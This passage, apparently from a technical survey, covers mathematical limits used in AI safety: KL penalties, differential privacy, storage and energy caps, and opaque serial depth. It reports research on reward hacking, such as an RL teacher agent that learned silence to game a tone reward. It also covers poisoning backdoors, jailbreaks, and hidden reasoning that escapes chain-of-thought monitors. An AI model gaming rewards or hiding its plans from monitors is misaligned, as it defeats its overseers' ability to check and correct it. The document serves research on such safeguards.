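The formula also contains a conserved quantity. Suppose an automatic checker gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, and some accepted answers are hacks, meaning they are incorrect. The optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the share of hacks among accepted answers keeps its reference value, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves. If the reference passes the check 20% of the time and a tenth of those passes are hacks, hacks rise from 2% to 10% of all answers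 as the pass rate approaches 100%.

Unlike a² − b², this quantity depends only on behaviour, and it separates harmful answers from useful ones. But it is exact only when the probabilities for each prompt can change independently. In a real network, training on one prompt also changes the answers to others, and *Wrong the Same Way* finds that this effect can suppress or amplify hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes, but not the direction of the change.

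### An imitator is not the person it imitates

In language models, the reference is usually a network trained to predict human text rather than a trusted person. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, an imitator presses it 0.1% of the time, and an agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero and the person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

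Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an ideal Bayesian imitator has a worse problem. The imitator considers every computable rule for how the person might behave, and gives a rule whose program is n bits long an initial weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. For any such rule, there is another under which the person behaves identically until some event E, then pursues maximum reward. If the second rule's program is 30 bits longer, it has about 2⁻³⁰ of the first rule's weight.

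Until E happens, both rules make the same predictions, so no amount of data can lower this fraction. A reinforcement learner can wait for E and then pursue maximum reward, with a total divergence from the reference of at most 30 bits, or 21 nats. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

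In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues used the language model Mixtral as both the reference and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Each conversation of 256 tokens had a fixed total budget of 10 or 20 nats. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used most of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence, and staying silent after that used very little.

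Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the team asked whether even one in 22,000 real teachers would sit in silence while a student apologised for bothering them. They thought not, so the agent had probably moved much further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour. A separate language model judged the original Mixtral transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, the share of silent turns was just as large with 10 nats and larger with 20. The total divergence therefore matters more than the divergence per token, which developers usually report.

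The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every rule that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true rule is among them, a policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the person being imitated. When the rules disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute this imitator for a language model.

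### Rewards with heavy tails

Staying close to even a perfectly trustworthy reference is not enough if the reward model sometimes makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference, some policies get arbitrarily high average reward while their KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero.

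For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for large t. Answers with a reward above a million then have probability 10⁻¹², and their average reward is two million. A policy that produces them once in 10,000 answers gains about 200 in average reward, at a cost of

10⁻⁴ × ln(10⁻⁴/10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.002 nats.

If those rewards come from errors, the policy is no more useful than the reference. With a light tail, where the reward exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires a divergence of close to 200 nats from the reference when t is large.

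If the error has a light tail and is independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty eventually produces arbitrarily good behaviour. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their rewards consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of answers would have moved the network 13 nats from the reference and raised the average reward by only 0.026. So this failure seems unlikely with those models, although their errors are probably not independent of quality. A cap on the reward would also prevent it.

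### Stronger penalties

Another response is to replace KL with a measure that penalizes large values of the ratio P/Q more heavily. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of this ratio over the new model's answers, minus one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an event with probability p under the reference has probability at most √(p × average ratio) under the new model. The table compares three limits of 5 nats for an event with p = 10⁻⁹.

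| Quantity limited to 5 nats | Largest probability of the event |
|---|---|
| Average of the log ratio (KL) | 0.27 |
| Log of the average ratio (chi-squared) | 0.0004 |
| Log of the largest ratio | 0.00000015 |

Huang and colleagues add this penalty by changing only one line of a common training method. They prove that the resulting model performs comparably to any policy that the training data covers well, so errors in poorly covered regions do less damage. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) responds to Kwa and colleagues more directly. It uses Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL and stricter measures, and shows that a fixed limit on divergence prevents unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of reward tails.

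*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead corrects the reward model so that it gives cautious scores to unfamiliar answers. With this change, the KL penalty was unnecessary.

None of these penalties limits the total drift if developers periodically replace the reference with the current model, as some training methods do. Each round multiplies the probability of an answer by another exp(r/β). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that k rounds therefore have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of β/k. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, one round can multiply an answer's probability by up to 2.7, and twenty rounds by up to 485 million. In experiments, resetting the reference still gave a higher true reward than training in a single stage, so developers have a good reason to do it.

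### KL and forgetting

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, which can include refusing harmful requests. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. In small experiments, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) fell on the same curve. Reinforcement learning forgot less because it tended to find solutions closer to the original model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes an R² of 0.96 for the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting.

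Later work found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation across models, methods and datasets was 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and an often negative one on another, with only six data points per combination. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that performance on old tasks fell as KL rose when models were trained with evolution strategies, which test random changes to the weights, but found no such association with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests that how well internal circuits are preserved explains some of the forgetting that KL does not.

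A likely reason for the disagreement is that these studies mostly measure KL on the wrong inputs. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL measured on the old task's prompts bounds the loss of performance on that task. The usual penalty measures KL only on the new task's prompts, so it protects old behaviour only if the two sets of prompts are similar. A model trained on mathematics could stay very close to its reference on every mathematics problem and still change its answers to requests for weapons.

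Drift does seem to matter for refusals. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL from the starting model grew, though less in larger models. Helpfulness dropped consistently at around 0.3 nats per token. That is 30 nats over a 100-token answer, and at that distance the rare-event bound guarantees nothing even about a one-in-a-billion event. The scores are reassuring for moderate drift, but they measure average behaviour and provide no guarantee.

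### Differential privacy

Differential privacy comes closest to a thermodynamic guarantee. It is a density-ratio bound whose reference is a model that nobody needs to build, namely the one that the same training would have produced without one particular record. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible results,

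Pr[A(X) in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(X′) in O] + δ,

as Imola, Boninsegna and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Quantiles with Smaller Error*, define it. The probabilities come from the randomness of training. The result can be the complete set of trained weights, so O might contain every network from which a certain attack recovers someone's phone number.

Ordinary SGD needs two changes to satisfy the definition, clipping and noise. Each step of the private version, DP-SGD, works as follows:

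1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. Compute each record's gradient separately, and shrink any gradient longer than C to length C.
3. Add the gradients together, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in every direction.
4. Divide by the batch size and take an ordinary step.

Clipping ensures that one record can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. For example, with a single weight, C = 1 and σ = 4, one record might move the sum from 0 to 1. A noisy sum of z is then exp[(2z − 1)/32] times as likely with the record as without it. This ratio exceeds e only if z is above 16.5, which has a probability of about 0.00005. The step is therefore private with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00005. The δ is necessary because Gaussian noise has no maximum value, so the ratio has no upper limit.

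The guarantee covers training in finite steps, with any loss function and any architecture. The bound on test error for Langevin dynamics needed infinitely small steps and a known stationary distribution, but this guarantee bounds each step separately and adds up the bounds.

Later processing can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the record again. This holds even if someone fine-tunes the model on other data, compresses it, or queries it with unlimited computing power. For any set of final outcomes, the definition already covers the set of trained weights that lead to an outcome in that set, so the same ε and δ apply to the outcomes. If the later processing is random, the argument holds for each possible result of the randomness, and therefore for the average.

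For a fixed δ, the smallest valid ε is therefore a monotone quantity, which can fall as people modify the model but cannot rise. As with Lieb and Yngvason's gorilla and clever scientist, it doesn't matter who modifies the model. The limit holds only if they don't use another copy of the record. An agent that finds the phone number on a website can repeat it, however privately its developers trained the model.

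Each further use of the data uses more of the privacy budget. If a company trains two models on the same records, with budgets ε₁ and ε₂, the bounds on the ratios multiply to e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the ε's add, and so do the δ's. Adding them over every step gives a bound for a training run with many thousands of steps. Modern accounting methods get a much smaller total than plain addition by tracking the whole distribution of the ratio instead of its worst case.

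### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion weights that Google trained this way from the start, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in a typical batch. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so training would draw each sequence about four times. The noise multiplier σ was only 0.61, so a sequence can shift the sum by 1.6 standard deviations of the noise on a step that uses it. Much of the privacy comes from keeping secret which steps use the sequence.

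Suppose one sequence contains a random ten-digit number that appears nowhere else. An attacker's best guess at the number would be right with probability 10⁻¹⁰ if the network were trained without that sequence, and with probability at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one in a billion, if it were trained with it, whatever the attacker does with the weights. Few results about neural networks give such a low bound on the probability of a specific harm.

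To test VaultGemma for memorisation, researchers gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They counted exact matches and continuations within 10% of the original. The test detected no memorised text from VaultGemma, but it did detect some from all the earlier and later Gemma models tested, which were trained without differential privacy.

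The limit on training greatly reduced the model's capability. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also tested the factual accuracy of the model's writing, and the last two rows of the table give the average percentage of claims that were accurate.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
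| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Accuracy when writing about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Accuracy when writing about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

The VaultGemma team compare their model to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older data and training recipe. But a loss of general knowledge is to be expected, because the training method treats a fact that appears in only a few sequences much like a secret.

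### Many records at once

The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of records. With ε = 2, removing one record changes a probability by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4. Removing records one at a time multiplies these factors, so the bound for k records is e^(2k). For 250 records this is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, which is too large to be a useful limit.

The guarantee becomes vacuous well before 250, because the allowance δ also grows. Each further factor of e² multiplies the δ's already there, and for 13 records the total exceeds 1. More careful accounting for groups might extend the range somewhat. Ordinary duplication also weakens the guarantee. The VaultGemma team sampled some documents up to seven times and counts repeated sequences as separate records, so the factor for seven copies is 1.2 million.

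An attacker who wants to plant a hidden behaviour can easily contribute more than 13 documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor barely changed as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion weights and datasets grew to as many as 260 billion tokens. Keeping the total factor at e² against 250 coordinated documents would require ε = 0.008 for each record, and much more noise than VaultGemma used.

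This weakness is closely tied to what makes private training possible. Differential privacy separates what depends on one record from what many records have in common, so a model can learn English under it only because millions of records contain English. For privacy, this distinction almost exactly matches the one between harmful and useful learning. It doesn't for dangerous chemistry that appears in hundreds of textbooks, which is harmful to learn even though many records contain it.

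### Copyrighted text

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) applies a similar idea to a model's outputs. For each copyrighted work, the reference is a model trained without that work. The paper's "near access-freeness" property limits how far the deployed model's answer to a prompt can diverge from the reference's.

The construction splits the training data into two parts, so that each work appears in only one, and trains a model on each. For any novel, at least one of the models was therefore trained without it. A combined model then gives each answer a probability proportional to the smaller of q₁ and q₂, the probabilities that the two models assign to it. If these smaller values add up to Z, no answer is more than 1/Z times as likely under the combined model as under either original. With Z = 0.25, a passage that the model trained without the novel would write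 once in 10³⁰ attempts has a probability of at most 4 in 10³⁰ under the combined model.

This can reduce quality much less than differential privacy does, because the two models need no noise. In the experiments, the protected models lost little quality. But the novel must be in only one part of the data, which is hard to ensure for a book that thousands of websites quote.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let users copy a work word for word. The guarantee applies to one prompt written independently of the training data. If a user extracts a text over 100 prompts and each allows a factor of 4, the combined factor is 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. A single prompt can also be enough if it contains the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect but which may lead the model to the protected wording.

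### When the reference is unsafe

All of these bounds are relative, so they can be no better than the reference. If the reference gives a harmful answer to some prompt 10% of the time, M = 10 allows the new model to do so every time. For the bound to be useful, this probability has to be low for each prompt. A reference that almost never helps with a cyberattack on average may help half the time after a well-crafted jailbreak, and for that prompt even M = 2 gives no guarantee. Poisoned training data can also plant a backdoor in the reference, and a new model that stays close to it will probably keep the backdoor.

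It is also hard to establish that a harm is rare enough. If testers see no harmful answers in N independent samples, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a harmful answer is below about 3/N. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion samples, and the result covers only prompts like the ones they tested.

Developers can repair a bad reference within a small budget, though the bounds do not require them to. Filtering out a harm that occurs 10% of the time uses only −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, and even filtering out one that occurs 99% of the time uses 4.6 nats.

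*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an algorithm that combines k models, at least s of which are believed to be safe, without needing to know which ones. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that answer, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it accepts no answer in R rounds, it returns no answer.

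The resulting risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With three models, two of which cause harm once in a million answers, R = 10 gives a risk of at most one in 100,000, even if the third model is malicious. The method works against harms that no inspector could detect, such as a secret message hidden in an image, because the other models would be very unlikely to produce that exact image.

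The drawback is that the system often declines to answer. If Z is the sum, over all answers, of the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give each answer, the chance of no answer is (1 − Z)^R. For R = 10, this is 3% when Z = 0.3 but 90% when Z = 0.01, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the output distributions of even harmless language models may overlap very little. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) avoids refusals by choosing among the rejected answers, which adds a risk that this last choice is unsafe. Neither method helps if all the models share a fault, and many jailbreaks work on models from different developers.

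A reference may also be safe only because it is weak. A small model might have a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a working cyberattack, and the same chance of proving a difficult theorem. Best-of-400 selection keeps both probabilities below 4 × 10⁻⁷. Training that made the proof likely would have to violate the ratio bound, which would then no longer limit the probability of the attack.

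## Limits set by memory, computation and energy

A developer could directly limit how much a network can store, how long it can compute or how much energy it can use, instead of starting from a weak reference model. Such limits need no trusted reference, and no prompt can remove them, but useful work draws on the same resources.

### How much a network can store

A network with P weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16P) possible states, so it cannot hold more than 16P bits of information about its training data, however it is trained. In practice, networks seem to store much less. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models store about 3.6 bits per weight.

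Measuring this required data that a network could only memorise. The experiment used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token contains log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits, and it has no pattern that could shorten it. If a trained network gives a sequence probability p, its predictions can be used to encode the sequence in −log₂ p bits. A sequence that takes 100 bits to encode this way therefore counts as 604 bits memorised. As the dataset grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits, or 35,700 full sequences, for a network with 6.86 million weights.

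The networks in these tests had between 100,000 and 20 million weights. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most, so these figures are lower bounds on capacity. A guarantee needs an upper bound, and the only proven one is 16 bits per weight.

Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight from experiments with synthetic facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for adapters on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and notes that their true capacity may be higher. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers trained on random labels stored about 0.8 bits.

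At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights stores about 450 MB, and one with 8 billion stores 3.6 GB. Morris and colleagues estimate that one 8-billion-weight model was trained on about 7 TB of text. Unless it compressed that text, the model can have memorised at most about one part in 2,000 of its training data word for word.

The limit also predicts how well an attacker can tell whether a given text was in the training data. For a model with 1.56 billion weights, Morris and colleagues predicted an attack score of 0.95 after training on 19 million sequences and 0.55 after training on 171 million, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The measured scores were 0.96 and 0.55. These scores are averages over all the sequences, so a model that retains almost none of its training data may still store one person's phone number. Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee because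 it covers each record separately.

The limit gives little protection against dangerous knowledge. The 450 MB can hold 45,000 harmful documents of 10 kB each, and one may be enough to cause harm. The same limit applies to useful documents. A model can also work out an answer it never stored, or read it on a website.

A storage limit is more useful for fine-tuning. If outsiders are allowed to add only an adapter of 100,000 weights, and each weight stores 2 bits, they can add about 25 kB of new information. That is too little to hold a library of chemistry papers, but it may be enough to switch off the model's refusals, which requires little new knowledge.

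### Why a fixed number of layers limits sequential work

Suppose a language model is given a list of moves that shuffle five cups and has to find the final order. The obvious method is to follow the moves one at a time. A transformer processes the whole list in parallel, but its layers run one after another. A longer list adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so a long enough list has too many moves for the model to follow one at a time.

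A model can remove this limit by writing out its intermediate steps, which is called a chain of thought. Each token the model writes goes back into the first layer as input, so the next pass can continue from the result of the last one. A model that writes down the order of the cups after every move has only one easy step to do per move.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. The cup problem is not in this class. With T written steps, a transformer can carry out any computation that a circuit of T gates can, provided its width grows with the logarithm of the input length. If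 the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, Li and colleagues prove that the transformer stays within AC⁰, and *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) describes the gain under other assumptions as modest.

Written steps also matter in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which a model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of a set of school mathematics problems when it wrote out intermediate steps, and 5.2% after researchers trained it to answer without them.

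These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, and at realistic lengths the limit can be very loose. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate that 32 layers are enough for tasks like the cup problem with up to 107 moves, and 80 layers for up to 440,000. Every four extra layers double the length. For deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. These results show only that suitable weights exist, and they assume slightly idealised attention, but in the paper's experiments the depth that training required closely matched the theory.

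### Opaque serial depth

The limit on sequential work matters for safety because people or other models can read a chain of thought and look for signs of bad intentions. If a harmful plan takes more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write some of it down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next.

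Computing a network's depth starts with breaking the network into operations on at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers has depth 3, because the first round adds four pairs, the second adds two pairs and the third adds the last pair. In general, adding n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, so the depth doesn't depend on how programmers divided the network into layers. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth, which is enough for a guarantee.

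For Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the bound, which reaches 4,490 at the maximum of 32,768 tokens. For Gemma 3 27B, the largest model analysed by hand, the bound is 11,662.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow any operation that turns two 32-bit numbers into one. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, this gives a depth of roughly

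L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and a width of 1,152, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Their more careful count is 1,954. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, its whole computation may be almost 20 million operations deep, but at most 1,954 of them in a row are hidden from a reader.

Other designs can hide much more.

| Design | What the model passes on unread | Opaque serial depth |
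|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Activations, but only from earlier layers to later ones | One pass through the layers |
| Looped transformer | Activations, through repeated layers | Multiplied by the number of loops |
| Latent reasoning | Activations in place of written steps | Multiplied by the number of hidden steps |
| Opaque long-term memory | Activations saved between conversations | No fixed limit |

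A thousand latent steps would increase the depth of Gemma 3 1B's computation from 1,954 to about 2 million. Among open-weight models that write out their chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues find none with a depth above 17,000. They expect the depth of standard transformers to double only every three to four years if past scaling trends continue.

The depth depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, starts from random tokens and revises a whole block of text in up to 48 rounds, passing both tokens and vectors from each round to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) computed a depth of 608,016 if the vectors are unreadable, 28.6 times that of the corresponding standard model. They also restricted each vector to its eight likeliest tokens and found no loss of performance on tests of mathematics, science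 and coding. If the intermediate states count as readable on that basis, the depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the standard model. Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, and doubt that interpreting internal states can fully replace a written chain of thought, especially as models grow.

The measure has already entered public debate. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) described fears that OpenAI's Astra was a step towards opaque reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may be part of the reason, but say the cause is unclear.

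The strength of opaque serial depth as a guarantee is that ordinary fine-tuning can't increase it. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and it changes only if someone changes the architecture or the way the model runs. Its main weakness is that nobody knows how much depth a particular harm requires. Complexity theorists believe that some problems need long sequential computation, but nobody has proved that planning a cyberattack takes more than 17,000 steps. The count can also mislead, because it can include steps that don't make a model more dangerous. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 12,200 of the steps come from repeatedly normalising tables of 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues consider these steps harmless and regard counting them as a flaw in their definition.

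A fixed depth also doesn't fix how well a model can reason without writing. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better are better at this, and that some architectural changes improve it too. Low depth doesn't ensure that the written reasoning is honest or even legible. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as readable even if reinforcement learning has garbled it, because otherwise no one could calculate the depth in advance.

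### Landauer's limit

The limit on energy comes directly from the second law. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has entropy k ln 2, where k = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was, which leaves it with no entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, and at temperature T this takes kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 K, that is

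1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

AI chips use far more energy than this limit requires. Nvidia's B200 draws about 1,000 watts and performs roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers at its rated peak, so each operation takes about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. An operation that turns two 16-bit numbers into one erases at least 16 bits. If those bits are random, Landauer's minimum for erasing 16 of them is about 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, roughly a ten-millionth of what the chip uses.

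The limit applies only to erasure, so reversible computing could in principle get below it. If a circuit replaces the bits a and b with a and "whether a and b differ", b can still be recovered, so the step has no minimum energy. An AND gate that keeps only its output does erase information, because an output of 0 could come from three inputs. Reversible methods exist even for gradient descent, but they have to keep enough information to undo every step.

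D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, apply the limit to one of the simplest learning problems, which is fitting a line y = wx to n noisy data points. They assume that the computer erases the data afterwards and keeps only the slope. The minimum energy is then

kT ln 2 × (n × entropy of one data point − entropy of the slope),

with the entropies in bits. In standard 32-bit format, a normally distributed number has about 26.5 bits of entropy, so x and y together have about 53. They share some information, which brings the total down to 51.8 bits if the signal has four times the variance of the noise. For a million points the minimum is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, a third of what the B200 uses for a single operation.

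The formula also shows why energy doesn't distinguish good learning from bad. Reversing the sign of every y changes the slope from w to −w, which could turn good advice into bad, but the minimum energy stays the same. Almost all of that energy goes into erasing the data, and very little depends on what the computer has learned.

### Superintelligence and perpetual motion

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence hopes for a stronger result. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, Lawrence calls the promise of superintelligence as silly as that of perpetual motion, though a footnote limits this claim to a superintelligence "singularity". The argument starts from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to lower entropy without doing work. One resolution is that the demon has to erase its records, which produces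 heat by Landauer's principle. Lawrence wants a similar law for intelligence in general, and has begun with an abstract system that is closed to outside observers and whose entropy rises under constraints. Lawrence derives a principle equivalent to Landauer's from this system, but expects to find mathematical errors in the work and says it is still far from its goal.

Even if the mathematics is correct, the comparison is flawed, because a car that needs no fuel would violate the conservation of energy, whereas a superintelligent computer could take its power from the grid. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human intelligence at that power, and Landauer's limit gives no reason to doubt that a data centre using millions of times as much could do better. The argument is stronger against a singularity in the literal sense of endless growth, because a finite supply of energy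 allows only a finite number of erasures. But AI could far surpass people long before reaching such a limit.

### The minimum cost of cognitive work

Some AI safety researchers make a related argument about "cognitive work", meaning directed changes to the information in the world that would be unlikely to happen by chance. Trained weights are an extremely unlikely arrangement of bits, and producing such an arrangement takes a minimum amount of physical work. One hope is that it takes far more cognitive work to threaten humanity than to be economically useful. If so, a limit on cognitive work could rule out the threat and still allow useful systems.

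The premise about physical work is correct, but the minimum is tiny. Setting all 16 billion bits of a billion-weight model takes at least 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, which a one-watt lamp uses in less than a ten-billionth of a second. The minimum is the same whatever values the bits are set to, including values that make the model useless.

Critics return to the network trained on random labels, which can take a lot of computation and energy to train and still be useless. Defenders reply that work counts only if it connects to something in the world. For example, a model that rules out two of four equally likely answers to a chemistry question reduces the user's uncertainty by one bit. This reply explains why the network trained on random labels is useless, but it doesn't help to identify harm, because an eight-digit code contains about 27 bits whether it opens a bicycle lock or a weapons store.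 Copying is also a problem for any budget of this kind, because someone who steals the weights avoids nearly all of the computation and energy needed for training.

### Schaffer's conservation law

A much older conservation law in machine learning concerns the ability to generalize. In *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994), Cullen Schaffer argued that any learner's gains over guessing on some problems must equal its losses on others, if every possible problem counts equally and the learner is tested only on inputs it has not seen.

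Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and a learner sees the labels of six. The other two labels can be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If the learner predicts 00, it gets 2, 1, 1 and 0 of them right in the four cases, an average of one out of two. Any other prediction has the same average, so no learner can do better on average than random guessing across the four cases.

The law is exact, but it depends on giving all problems equal weight, and the problems people face are not typical of all possible ones. There are about a million 20-bit inputs, and therefore 2^1,048,576 possible labellings. Programs of up to 1,000 bits can describe fewer than 2^1,001 of these, yet many real tasks have regularities that a fairly short program can capture. When a learner favours such regularities, its successes are offset by failures on patternless labellings, which almost nobody needs to predict.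 Designing a toxin and designing a medicine both rely on regularities in chemistry, so the law allows a learner to be good at both.

### When a cap on ability prevents harm

A cap on a resource can prevent harmful behaviour and still allow useful behaviour only if the harmful behaviour needs more of that resource. This may be the case for memory in a product with a narrow purpose. A model with 10 million weights stores about 4.5 MB, which could be enough to sort customers' emails but too little for broad expertise in biology. In a general-purpose assistant, a cap low enough to prevent the harm would also remove a great deal of useful knowledge. Limits based on energy or Schaffer's law can't separate harmful from useful behaviour even in a narrow product, because the minimum energy is the same for good and bad answers and Schaffer's average includes problems that never arise.

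Unlike the other limits, opaque serial depth doesn't cap a model's total ability, because the model can reason at any length if it writes its reasoning down. The limit applies equally to a long proof and a long plan for sabotage, but both have to pass through the text, so a monitor that reads it may be able to tell them apart. This makes it the most promising of these limits for safety, although it relies on the monitor and on the text meaning what it appears to mean. It also doesn't prevent harms that take little reasoning, such as repeating a password from the prompt.

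## Barrier functions and sensitivity limits that are built in

Nobody knows how much opaque serial depth a given harm requires. Control engineers, who design autopilots and power-grid regulators, avoid this problem by first deciding which states a machine must never enter. They then construct a quantity whose behaviour proves that the machine never enters those states.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

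A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles down. It is zero at the state where the system should come to rest and positive everywhere else, and it falls along every path until the system gets there. For a system that obeys x′ = −x, where x′ is the rate of change of x, the function V = x² works, because dV/dt = 2x × (−x) = −2x², which is negative whenever x is not zero.

A barrier function proves that a system stays out of an unsafe set. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions for a smooth function B of the state:

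1. B is positive at every unsafe state.
2. B is zero or negative at every starting state.
3. Wherever B is exactly zero, it is falling.

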